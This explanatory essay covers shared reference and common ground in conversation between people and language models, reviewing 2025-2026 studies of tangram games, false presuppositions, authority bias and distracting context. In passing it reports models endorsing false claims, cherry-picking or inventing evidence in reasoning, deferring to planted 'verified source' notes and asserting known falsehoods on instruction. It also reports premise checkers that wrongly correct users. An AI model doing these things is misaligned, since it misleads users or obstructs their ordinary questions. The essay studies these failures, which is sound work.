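Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark showed in 1996 that such names depend on who is talking to whom. People in different conversations chose the same term for the same everyday object only about 10% of the time, although people within one conversation varied little. A pair who had to distinguish several shoes might call one of them "the penny loafer", and would often keep that name even when it was the only shoe left and "the shoe" would have been enough. Strictly, the longer name gives more information than the exchange requires, but both partners already know which picture it refers to. Speakers were more likely to keep such a name with the partner who had agreed to it than with a new one. Brennan and Clark therefore called these names conceptual pacts.

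Psychologists still disagree about how closely a name is tied to the partner it was agreed with. In a 2002 study by Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar, a new speaker used names that listeners had agreed on with someone else, and the listeners found the objects about as quickly as they had with the original partner. People may keep using some names simply because they have used them recently. So to show that two partners have a pact, a researcher has to compare them with people who talked about the same things but not to each other.

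### People and models in the same game

Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi ran a repeated reference game with models in 2024. The models understood a partner's shortened descriptions nearly as well as people did, but kept their own descriptions long unless heavily prompted to shorten them. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) tested a version without pictures, to check whether trouble processing images was the cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had to describe everyday items without naming them. Neither became more efficient, nor did the smaller models in the study. Models often wrote longer messages and introduced new words as the game went on.

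*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, February 2026) complicates the earlier findings. It compares pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. Each pair played 50 rounds with ten tangram figures, in five blocks that each included every figure once. The partners took turns describing, and after every round both saw which figure was meant and which one the matcher had chosen. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human. They kept data from 109 students.

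They measured word overlap by dividing the number of words two descriptions share by the number of distinct words across the two. "The person ice skating" and "the ice skater" share two of five distinct words, so their overlap is 0.4.

| | Two people | Person and GPT-5 | Two copies of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices in the first block | 81% | 54% | 56% |
| Right choices by the end | 93% | 70% | 99% |
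| Words per description in the last block | 6 | 30 | 56 |
| Overlap with the previous block, at the end | 0.43 | 0.30 | about 0.86 |

The mixed pairs of people and models improved significantly on all three measures, so the study's full title goes too far in adding that people and models do not form conventions with each other. But the improvements were small, and the mixed pairs ended up less accurate than pairs of people were at the start. The GPT-5 pairs became almost perfectly accurate without saving any effort, since their descriptions had started at 58 words.

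People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. When people worked with each other, 68% of their descriptions only said what a figure looked like, such as an ice skater, compared with 5% in GPT-5 pairs. The rest listed shapes and angles, or combined these with a likeness. When people were paired with GPT-5, they often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt.

Jones and colleagues then tested whether this was only a matter of style. They told GPT-5 to describe things by what they resemble, to be very brief, and to get briefer as the game went on. The mixed pairs' messages became as short as those between two people, and 59% of participants thought they had a human partner, compared with 12% for GPT-5 without these instructions. Accuracy rose slightly, but both accuracy and word overlap stayed well below the levels for two people. Pairs of GPT-5 copies given the same instructions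 did well and were brief, although the researchers had adjusted the wording on games of exactly this kind.

Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar ways of seeing the figures before they can agree on names. That may be right, but the success of the GPT-5 pairs could also have a simpler explanation. Once a matcher has learned which figure goes with a particular 56-word description, it can find the figure again by recognising the description, without seeing any likeness in the picture. This works with a partner that repeats itself almost word for word, but less well with a person who says "the ice skater" and expects the matcher to see a skater in the figure. Comparing the mixed pairs' accuracy when the person gave the descriptions with their accuracy when GPT-5 did would help to separate the two explanations.

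Directors normally reused more of a description if it had worked, but GPT-5 did not when its matcher was a person. This is a less likely cause of the mixed pairs' shortfall, because they still fell short when the new instructions led GPT-5 to reuse more of what had worked.

### Shared words without a shared history

High word overlap may mean that partners have adapted to each other, or that each would describe the figure that way to anyone. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, June 2026) controls for the second possibility. It compares 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents, which played a tangram game with a board of 20 pieces, to recordings of 42 pairs of people.

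As a control, the researchers create artificial pairs by taking a round about the same shape from each of two sessions and treating the two rounds as one conversation. For example, Ann and Ben might come to call the shape "the batman", while Cara and Dev, in another session, call it "the bird". The two rounds come from about the same point in each game and, as far as possible, have the same number of turns and the same outcome. Both sides of an artificial pair have therefore talked about the shape before, but with somebody else. If partners share words because of what they have said to each other, the artificial pairs should share far fewer words.

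| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds solved | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Turns per solved round, first 20 rounds | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Turns per solved round, whole session | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Content words late in the session, compared with the start | about 30% | about 90% |
| Turns with a shared expression, real pairs | about 20% | 98% |
| Turns with a shared expression, artificial pairs | very few | 98% |

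Shared vocabulary almost vanished when people were artificially paired with someone they had not played with. The 21 artificial human pairs had only 14 shared expressions in total, all of them in eight pairs. For GPT-5 agents, whether the two had ever played together made no detectable difference to how much vocabulary they shared. The agents solved rounds in fewer turns than people, but only because each turn was so long. Over whole sessions, they used about 129 words per round, compared with about 21 for people.

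The control shows that shared words are poor evidence of grounding between models, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-5 had no pacts at all. With turns of about 59 words, two descriptions of the same piece will almost always share an expression, so the score was near its maximum before partners had any chance to raise it. In a second analysis, which counted how much shared material each round contained, real GPT-5 pairs scored slightly higher than artificial ones in the middle of the game. The agents were also all copies of one model. An artificial GPT-5 pair is therefore most like one person talking to two different partners, and we would expect that person to use similar words with both.

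The finding that GPT-5 didn't shorten its descriptions is better supported, with two reservations. First, a session ended as soon as an agent revealed a piece's label, so agents mentioned each piece only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that people had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention. Second, the task didn't penalize GPT-5 for extra words, although people weren't told to be brief either.

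The two studies conflict on whether a shared history helps GPT-5. In the game that Jones and colleagues used, accuracy between copies of the model rose from 56% to 99%. In the other game, failures became more common as play went on. The studies used different boards, roles and model settings. Jones and colleagues report that a third study, by Zeng and others in 2026, used pictures of baskets and found that two models became less accurate over time.

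### Two ways of training a model to shorten

Models can learn to shorten their descriptions from examples of people doing it. Hua, Wang and Artzi took 2,000 television scripts and used a program that finds repeated references to the same thing. Characters often introduce something at length and then refer to it briefly. From these passages the researchers built two kinds of comparison for preference training:

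- At a later mention, the model should prefer the short phrase the character used to the long phrase from the first mention.
- At a first mention, the model should prefer the long phrase, since the listener can't yet know what the short one refers to.

Without the second kind, a model might learn to be brief with people who don't know what it is talking about. The researchers also taught the model to write a special marker before each repeated mention, so that it would distinguish first mentions from later ones.

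The researchers tested the trained models on the game without pictures, which has four items and six rounds. Gemma's messages shrank from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's from 48 to 42, while GPT-4o-mini, playing the listener, got better at picking the right item. People's messages shrank to 17 characters. This comparison somewhat favors people because the researchers excluded the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their wording, reasoning that they had probably misread the instructions. Training barely affected the models' scores on a general test of ability.

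In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to shorten its descriptions without human examples of shortening. A speaker model and a listener model played repeated rounds with the same four pictures. In each round, the speaker produced four descriptions, and the listener guessed the picture from each. Training then favoured the shortest successful description over any that were longer or had failed. For example, if the descriptions have 12, 7, 5 and 3 words and the listener guesses correctly from all but the three-word one, training favours the five-word description over the other three.

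This procedure never compares a description with an earlier one of the same picture, so it doesn't directly teach the model to shorten its descriptions over time. In the first round, a three-word description will often fail. By the fourth round, the listener has seen longer descriptions of the same picture, so the same three words may be enough, and the model learns to use them at that point.

Vaduguru and colleagues then had people play the listener. Over a game with photographs, the model's messages became 41% shorter and its success rate rose by 16%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and its success rate rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this model than to the comparison models.

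Both parts of the reward were necessary. A model rewarded only for success learned to repeat whatever had worked, and its messages grew 7% longer over the game. When the reward was only for brevity, a simulated listener's guesses were little better than chance. Raters who grade one reply at a time don't give a model either signal in this form.

In these games, though, the model always spoke and the person always listened. The games therefore did not test whether the model could take up a name that a person had coined, which is where the mixed pairs of Jones and colleagues often failed. The television scripts include conversations in which one character adopts another's phrase, but the model also did all the describing in the tests that followed.

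### When each partner knows something different

Both players in a reference game see the same pictures, but at work one person often knows the budget and another the deadline, and they have to combine what they know. *The Collaboration Gap*, a 2025 paper by Tim Davidson and colleagues, tested this with mazes. Two models each saw a map with parts missing and had to agree on every move. Many models that solved mazes well alone did much worse in pairs. It often helped to let the stronger model start, even if a weaker one then took over, which suggests that the first few messages shape the rest of the conversation.

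*MT-PingEval* (2026), by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, tested whether models benefit from conversation itself. Two models with different private information had a fixed total amount of text, and the researchers varied the number of turns they could divide it into. With 1,000 words, for example, partners might send two messages of 500 or ten of 100. In many of the games, the models did no better with more turns than when one summarised what it knew and the other acted on the summary at once. More turns could have helped by letting a model ask for only the fact it was missing. People had similar success with less text.

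This fits what GPT-5 did with the tangrams. A model that puts everything into its first description gains little from the replies, which may never show which parts its partner needed. This approach can work well when one long message is enough, but it makes little use of the main advantage of conversation over a letter, which is that speakers can adjust to each other's replies.

### What people take a chatbot to remember

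People also bring expectations about shared knowledge to chatbots. In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025) had 32 Hungarian university students chat in English with Meta's BlenderBot about whatever they liked, on three days in a row. Their conversations averaged 344 words on the first day and 439 on the second, and stayed at that length on the third.

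On the second day, nine of the 32 students opened by referring back to the day before, and eight did so on the third. One wrote "Hi again, how's nursing school?", assuming the chatbot still had the life it had described the day before. Another checked whether it remembered, asking "Hi Blender, remember me?" Some students had no interest in getting acquainted, including one who began the second day by asking for a pancake recipe.

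Dombi and colleagues looked at what else the students treated as common ground. The safest assumption was that the chatbot shared their general knowledge, and a chat about *Game of Thrones*, for example, went smoothly. Students also expected the chatbot to understand idioms, irony and hints, and were often disappointed. When one asked "Cat got your tongue?", it replied that this was exactly what had happened and that it was angry with its cat. Another student said they didn't like stand-up comedy, but a few turns later the chatbot recommended a stand-up comedian for the second time.

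Contradictions did more damage because they undid what the conversation had already established. One student recalled that the chatbot disliked snakes and asked it to confirm. It answered that it loved snakes and kept several. When the student tried again, it said it was not a fan of snakes, and the student left without saying goodbye. In Clark and Schaefer's terms, the student had presented something for acceptance and could no longer tell whether the chatbot's acceptance was reliable.

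BlenderBot was a weak chatbot even by the standards of 2025, so its mistakes provide little evidence about current models. The students' messages are more likely to remain useful, though the researchers inferred from them what students took for granted, without asking the students. A student who writes "May the force be with you" may assume that the chatbot knows *Star Wars*, or may want to find out whether it does.

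### What memory across sessions can add

Several chatbots now keep notes from earlier conversations, which deals with the simplest problem in the Hungarian study. A model with a record of yesterday's conversation can answer "remember me?" truthfully, and the user doesn't have to explain the same project twice. But the tangram games suggest that a record isn't enough. GPT-5 had access to the whole game so far in every round with a person, and the pair still failed to settle on names. Memory would extend that record over weeks, but it wouldn't teach the model to adopt a shared name like "the ice skater".

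A record that only one side knows about is also not common ground, just as Betty's visit was not when she wrote to Fred and Barney separately. If a model has stored, without telling the user, that their "usual report" covers sales in the north, the user can't safely ask for "the usual report" until something shows that the model will interpret the phrase correctly. A reply that begins "Here is the northern sales report, as before" would show this.

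An assistant that makes pacts with several people would have to remember each name and who agreed to it. If a team shares an assistant, and one member has agreed with it to call a failing supplier "the iceberg", the name will puzzle a colleague who wasn't there. The assistant would also have to drop some agreements, since chatbot users sometimes start a new session specifically to escape a misunderstanding.

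Wang and colleagues' artificial pairs suggest a way to test whether memory does more than store facts. Researchers could have people work with an assistant for several weeks, then secretly swap its notes with those from another user who had done the same kind of work. If the user and assistant had developed their own terms, the swap should lead to longer messages and more repairs. If hardly anything changed, the notes would have contained little specific to that partnership.

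## Questions that rest on a false assumption

Partners can build false beliefs into their common ground as easily as true ones. In an example from *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, by Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), Peter believes that France has a king, and Mary knows that it doesn't. Peter asks her, "How old is the king of France?", which presupposes that there is one. If Mary answers "65", she gives Peter reason to think that she also believes France has a king.

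"The king of France is 65" and "The king of France isn't 65" assert opposite things, but both assume that France has a king. So does the question "Is the king of France 65?" If Peter asks this, Mary can't correct his assumption by answering yes or no, or by giving a different age, so she has to object to the question itself.

### Why hearers let assumptions in

The philosopher David Lewis explained in 1979 why people so rarely object to such assumptions. He compared a conversation to a baseball game, in which the score determines what a player may do next. In baseball, the score doesn't change to make a batter's early walk to first base correct, but in conversation it usually does change to make what someone says acceptable. If someone says something that makes sense only under a certain assumption, that assumption joins the common ground at that moment, as long as nobody objects. Lewis held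 that this accommodation happens only within limits and other things being equal.

Suppose a colleague arrives late and says that she had to drive her sister to the airport. Her listeners may not have known that she had a sister, but they accept it without comment. Otherwise she would have had to tell them first that she had a sister and wait for them to accept that. The listeners can't check the assumption, but they can expect her to follow the maxim of Quality, and she would know whether she has a sister.

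Peter is honest too, but he doesn't know much about France. Accommodation is a good policy when the speaker is both honest and well informed, so it can go wrong with Peter, as it can with a partner who plants a false assumption on purpose. Peter's mistake also becomes harder to correct once Mary has answered. In Clark and Schaefer's account, a relevant answer accepts the question, so answering "65" would make the king's existence part of what they both take for granted.

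### Moses and the ark

People also miss false assumptions in questions about things they know. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the story was about Noah and had been warned that some questions might contain a mistake.

These people probably missed the slip because they compared the question with their memory only roughly. Moses is enough like Noah to pass, whereas hardly anyone would miss the error if the question named Nixon. Another possibility is that they noticed the slip and politely answered the question they thought the experimenters meant. Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit tested this in 1991 and found that people who had to point out such errors were slower and less accurate than people who had to ignore them, which is hard to explain if everyone notices the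 errors anyway.

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" even though they know that Noah built the ark. This mistake, called the Moses illusion, shows that people can fail to use a fact they know without deferring to anyone. The failure is mild because "two" is the right answer to the same question about Noah, whereas a question about the age of the king of France has no right answer because France has no king.

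### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which should give them a chance to notice a false assumption. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, May 2026) tests whether they do. The researchers collected about 13,000 claims: 1,945 about health, 693 from science, and 10,418 based on Wikipedia. People had written the Wikipedia claims for a game that rewarded claims that were hard to judge. The researchers worded each claim as five different requests. One false claim puts the Great Sphinx east of the Nile, when it stands to the west.

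The six models were GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 32B, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each model both with reasoning and with little or no reasoning. A language model then classified each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or doing neither, and its labels closely matched those of three people on a sample of about 400.

| Wording | What the user writes about the Sphinx | False claims left unchallenged, six models with reasoning | True claims accepted, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning |
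|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Asks whether it is east of the Nile | 15–21% | 80% |
| Mild | Has heard that it is, and asks for more | 21–31% | 84% |
| Firm | Calls this widely accepted, and asks for further evidence | 24–37% | 86% |
| Writing request | Mentions credible sources, and asks for an article confirming it | 30–50% | 89% |
| Writing demand | Orders a report confirming it | 37–70% | 91% |

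Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models with reasoning still left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged, averaged over the five wordings. These figures include replies that took no position as well as endorsements. They also include the neutral wording, which assumes nothing, and the two writing tasks, where a model may argue for a false claim because the user asked for an argument. The mild and firm wordings are the fairest test of accommodation, but they state the claim or report that others believe it, so they don't strictly presuppose it as Peter's question presupposes a king. Sathyanathan and colleagues didn't give the requests to people, so there is no human score to compare with the models'.

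The models agreed more readily with claims that the user stated more strongly, whether the claims were true or false. Each reasoning model's overall accuracy changed by less than two points between the neutral and firm wordings, because accepting more true claims roughly offset challenging fewer false ones. Accuracy fell more clearly in the writing tasks.

Some of the benefit of reasoning came from doubting claims more often, whether they were true or false. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B went from challenging 55% of the false claims to 67%, but its acceptance of true claims fell from 77% to 70%. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both true and false claims.

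The researchers also read the reasoning behind 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of cases, the model had expressed doubt while reasoning. Most of those traces then went wrong through small errors in collecting supporting evidence, which later steps built on. In 43% of all the cases, the model had picked out favourable facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented what it cited. About 12% of all the traces contained invented evidence, nearly always in the writing tasks, which made up half the sample. A model can therefore use extra reasoning steps to build a case for what the user already believes instead of checking it.

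### When a model checks every assumption

Developers can make a model check a question's assumptions before answering. Typically, the program lists the assumptions, checks each one against documents or the model's own knowledge, and replies based on the results. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, August 2026) tests this and several other methods on four benchmarks, including one about cancer and one of simple factual questions built from a database. Unlike many earlier tests, it also measures how often each method objects to questions that have nothing wrong with them.

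In both small open models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the methods that were best at catching false assumptions tended to be worst at answering ordinary questions. Models that simply answered the question rarely caught a false assumption, but they also rarely corrected a user who was right.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues removed the listing step from the comparison. They gave the models assumptions that people had already identified and asked only whether each was true.

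| Gemini 3 Flash | False assumptions rejected | True assumptions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, from memory | 93% | 33% |
| Cancer, from memory, with reasoning | 98% | 22% |
| Cancer, with web search | 96% | 31% |
| Simple facts, from memory | 92% | 74% |
| Simple facts, with web search | 94% | 76% |

A program that called everything false would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Gemini came close to those scores on cancer, and the small models were often closer. The researchers conclude that the checkers reject whatever they can't confirm. Reasoning made Gemini's bias on cancer worse, and it similarly made Qwen 3 8B more sceptical.

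Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how often users' assumptions are false. The researchers labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false assumptions in about 13%. With a sample that small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%. They then calculated each method's expected score as

*P* × *V*(false) + (1 − *P*) × *V*(true),

where *P* is the share of questions with a false assumption and the two *V*s are the method's average scores on each kind of question.

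Take 1,000 questions, 130 of which rest on a false assumption. Suppose one model answers directly, catches 40% of the false assumptions (an invented figure) and never objects to a true one. Another checks everything, with the accuracy that Gemini reached on simple facts when it could search the web. If each question contains one assumption that matters, the results are:

| | Answers directly | Checks everything |
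|---|---|---|
| Objects to a false assumption (of 130) | 52 | 122 |
| Answers an ordinary question without objecting (of 870) | 870 | 661 |
| Handled correctly (of 1,000) | 922 | 783 |

The checker catches 70 more mistakes but wrongly corrects 209 users. The extra mistakes it catches would outnumber its wrong corrections only if more than about 31% of questions contained a false assumption. It would do worse on questions with several assumptions. If a question has three true assumptions, and each has an independent 76% chance of passing, the question passes only 44% of the time.

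Answering directly scored best overall in the researchers' evaluation, but their formula treats a missed mistake and a needless correction as equally bad. In the example, checking everything becomes worthwhile at 13% if a missed mistake does about three times as much harm as a needless correction. That ratio is plausible for a question about combining two medicines but not for one about film trivia. Wang and colleagues also point out that false assumptions may be more common in medicine and law, where ordinary users know less.

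Lewis's account suggests a reason not to check every assumption, even if models could check them much more reliably. Someone who asks what her father can eat after his operation presupposes that she has a father and that he has had an operation. No website can confirm either, and a sensible hearer accepts both. It makes more sense to check assumptions on which the user has no special authority, such as the belief that all patients must avoid dairy products after surgery. When a model can't determine whether an assumption is true, it can include the assumption in its answer, just as it can name the film when someone asks who played Annie. In the father's case, the answer might begin, "If his surgeon has already allowed solid food..."

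### Agreeing with a user and deferring to a source

In the firm and writing-request wordings, the user appealed to general acceptance or credible sources, so a model that gave in may have been deferring to those rather than to the user. Kumar and Chopra separated the two influences in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (September 2026). They asked eight models trivia questions and added one of two notes suggesting the same wrong answer. One note attributed the answer to "the verified source", and in the other the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of it. Both notes state the wrong answer explicitly, so the experiment tests trust rather than presupposition in the narrow sense.

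In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the verified-source note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. The exception was Gemini-3.1-Pro, and neither note made it give more wrong answers. The source had more influence than the user in most of the models, but OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. In the five open models, a hesitant source changed the fewest answers and a verified one the most, so the presence of a suggestion alone doesn't explain the effect.

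Kumar and Chopra then looked inside the open models. A model's internal state at a given point is a long list of numbers, *h*. They measured how this list shifts on average when a source endorses a wrong answer, and called the direction of that shift *v*. They could then remove whatever part of the state lay along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*,

where *h* · *v* measures how much of *v* the state contains. If the state were just (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). They did the same with a direction for endorsements by the user. The table shows how much each removal changed the models' agreement with wrong answers, in percentage points.

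| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with a wrong source | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0 | −34 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user or source direction mainly affected agreement with users or sources, respectively. The separation was weaker in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions were also nearly parallel in the models tested. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents the fact that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder represents who it was. Their experiments don't prove this interpretation.

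It is reasonable to trust a verified source more than a stranger who is "pretty sure", but "verified" was only a word in the prompt, and any web page can contain it. Training a model to resist its users' false claims may therefore not help much when it reads a false claim in its search results. A developer who tried to fix this by making the model ignore sources would lose the benefit of correct ones, and Kumar and Chopra did not test whether their intervention has this effect.

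### Did the model not know, or did it not object?

A model that answers that the king of France is 65 may lack the information that France is a republic. Or it may have the information but go along with the question anyway, because people in its training text usually do, or because raters preferred agreeable answers. Better information would fix only the first problem.

Lachenmaier and colleagues tested language models by asking about the same facts in two ways. The facts were the positions of four German parties on 38 issues, taken from an official voting guide. The researchers asked directly whether a party supported or opposed a policy, and they also asked loaded questions that presupposed the opposite of the party's real position, such as "Did the voters discover that the party is in favour of replacing the euro?" They asked every question three times, in German, and people read all the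 replies.

| | Direct questions answered correctly | False assumptions rejected | False assumptions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 38% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 10% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 21% | 31% |

The remaining replies were too vague to classify. Llama answered direct questions no better than chance, so missing knowledge could explain much of its trouble. GPT-4o's results depended strongly on what it knew. When it consistently got a fact wrong in direct questions, it accepted the false assumption in all three replies to 85% of the loaded questions. When it got all six direct answers right, it rejected the assumption in all three replies to 53% of them.

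That leaves 47% of the loaded questions on which GPT-4o had the fact right every time and still didn't object consistently. A general reluctance to say no can't fully explain this either, because three of the six direct questions required the answer no, and GPT-4o had given it each time. It evidently had more difficulty when a question about something else assumed the falsehood. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate the human habit of avoiding contradiction to spare the other person embarrassment. But models would give the same replies if they failed to notice the falsehood, as people do in the Moses illusion.

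These three models are old, but later evidence also supports a mixture of causes. The six reasoning models tested by Sathyanathan and colleagues failed to challenge an average of 19% of false claims when the wording was neutral and 30% when it was firm. If the claims they missed in the neutral wording are among those they missed in the firm one, missing knowledge could explain up to about two thirds of the failures in the firm wording, and the way the user put the claim caused the rest. Gemini 3 Flash could distinguish true from false assumptions about simple facts fairly well from memory. A high rejection rate alone would not show this ability, since many of the small models rejected nearly everything.

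Anthropic used paired questions when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It asked whether something existed, then asked how people usually applied it, and gave a model credit only for rejecting the premise both times. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and Mythos 5 came second, ahead of three other Claude models. Yet Mythos 5 did considerably better than Opus 4.8 on four tests of factual knowledge, which suggests that knowing more is not enough to make a model reject false premises. In other tests, Anthropic observed that Mythos 5 was more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline, which may have lowered its score here.

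Anthropic calls a model dishonest if it rejects a premise when asked directly but goes along when the user presupposes it. That standard would also count people as dishonest if they know Noah built the ark but answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it. The score also combines two causes of failure, because a model fails whether it accepts the premise only when the user presupposes it or also when asked directly. Reporting these separately would show how often a model doesn't know the premise is false and how often it knows but doesn't correct it.

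The evidence that models knowingly go along with falsehoods is clearer when they are instructed to do so. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model complied more often than recent models with instructions to assert claims it knew were false but judged fairly harmless. A user's innocent mistake exerts much less pressure than an explicit instruction, so this result can't establish why models accept false assumptions in ordinary questions.

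Users can avoid some of these errors by asking whether something is true before asking why. Gemini 2.5 Pro left 16% of false claims unchallenged when the user asked neutrally, compared with 24% when the user called them widely accepted. But neutral wording also raised the share of true claims it failed to confirm from 14% to 20%, so a user who asks neutrally is more likely to come away doubting something true.

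## Irrelevant, missing and unclear information

A request can mislead a listener even if everything in it is true. It may include an irrelevant detail, omit one that the answer depends on, or describe the right thing so unclearly that the listener picks the wrong one. These faults break the maxims of Relation, Quantity and Manner, respectively. Speakers usually break them by accident, in which case there is no implied meaning to look for.

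### Why listeners try to use every detail

People normally mention something because it matters, so a listener who hears a pointless detail will look for its point, as Wilson and Sperber's relevance theory predicts. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils calculated an answer from the two numbers, since nearly every number in a school exercise is there to be used.

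The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1995 that researchers had mistaken many inferences of this kind for bad reasoning. In one experiment, people read a short sketch of a man from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and judged how likely he was to be an engineer. They relied on the sketch and largely ignored the proportion of engineers to lawyers. But an experimenter who supplies a sketch seems to imply that it is useful. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz, Hilton and colleagues told some participants that a computer had put the sketch together at random, and those participants relied on it less.

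Language models learn from text in which most details matter, including many school exercises, so they may have picked up the same expectation. But people and programs often give models whole documents, old conversations and search results without checking what is relevant.

### A useless clause in an arithmetic problem

Freda Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding one irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem made the models of the time much less accurate. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues later reported accuracy drops of up to 65% and concluded that models match surface patterns instead of reasoning.

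In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) varied the added clause to look for the cause. Suppose Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. If the problem adds that 5 of the eggs are smaller than usual, a solver who thinks this must matter may subtract the 5 as well and get $8. A clause about the number 5 hanging on the henhouse door contains the same number but gives the solver less reason to use it.

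The table shows how each kind of clause changed the accuracy of three models from 2024, in percentage points, when they reasoned step by step:

| Added clause | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, without a number | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Neutral, with a number | −5.2 | −7.6 | −2.1 |
| Useless, but looks relevant | −17.1 | −30.3 | −15.6 |
| Needed, and adds a step to the calculation | −3.8 | −9.8 | −4.0 |

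A useless clause that looked relevant hurt performance about 3 to 4.5 times as much as one that made the problem take longer to solve. A stray number had some effect, and the length of the text had almost none. One would expect this of a solver who assumes that every detail is there for a reason.

The models' internal calculations also fit this explanation. Qu and Gomes took Llama's internal state from problems with a neutral clause and copied it, at different layers, into its work on problems with a distracting clause. At early layers, this fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 of 80 it had almost no effect. In other experiments, the model had settled which operations to perform by that layer but had not yet filled in the numbers. So its mistakes came mostly from deciding what to do with the clause, rather than from misreading it or doing the sums wrong.

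The researchers chose each clause because it was a plausible distraction, and they did not test people on the problems. Some people would probably also wonder whether Janet can sell the small eggs. The results therefore show what distracts these models, but not that they are more easily distracted than people are.

### Text that has nothing to do with the question

The presumption of relevance may not explain every case, because a sentence that nobody would think relevant can also affect a model's predictions. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had five small open models complete "The capital of Germany is" after various opening sentences. A model gives each possible next word a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score of "Berlin" by 1.8, although it doesn't mention Germany. The unrelated sentence "Computers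 perform mathematical simulations efficiently" lowered it by 2.3, which cuts the odds of "Berlin" against any word with an unchanged score to about a tenth of what they were (*e*^−2.3 ≈ 0.10).

The parts of the models that look for the right kind of answer mostly ignored the irrelevant sentence, but other parts carried its words forward. When the researchers stopped about ten of these parts (roughly 1% of all parts of that type) from reading the added text, the models regained 57% of the accuracy they had lost on four practical tasks.

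However, these models had only been pretrained, and a text that opens with computers may well continue "The capital of Germany is a centre of the software industry". A lower score for "Berlin" is therefore partly a sensible prediction that the writer will stick to the subject. The loss of accuracy on practical tasks is better evidence of a fault.

Irrelevant text also affects models that reason before answering. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven such models 11 existing tests with three kinds of extra text: a random document, someone else's chat, or a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

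| Gemini 2.5 Pro's score | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Lookalike passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tests | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Questions that need several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Customer service for a shop, with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Lookalike passages did the most harm on average, as the presumption of relevance predicts. The unrelated chat did the most harm when the task was also a conversation with a customer. A human assistant who found another customer's messages at the top of the file might also try to take them into account.

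Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80%, but that figure comes from a small model and depends on their use of the harmonic mean, which falls steeply when any one score is near zero. This model scored 0.8 on the shop task. With an ordinary average, its drop is about 45%, and Gemini's worst drop is 29% instead of 38%. Telling models how to handle the noise helped little. Rewarding a small model during training for picking out the useful information in its reasoning worked better, raising its average with unrelated chats from 34.8 to 40.8. All seven models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

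### Extra words in questions about pictures

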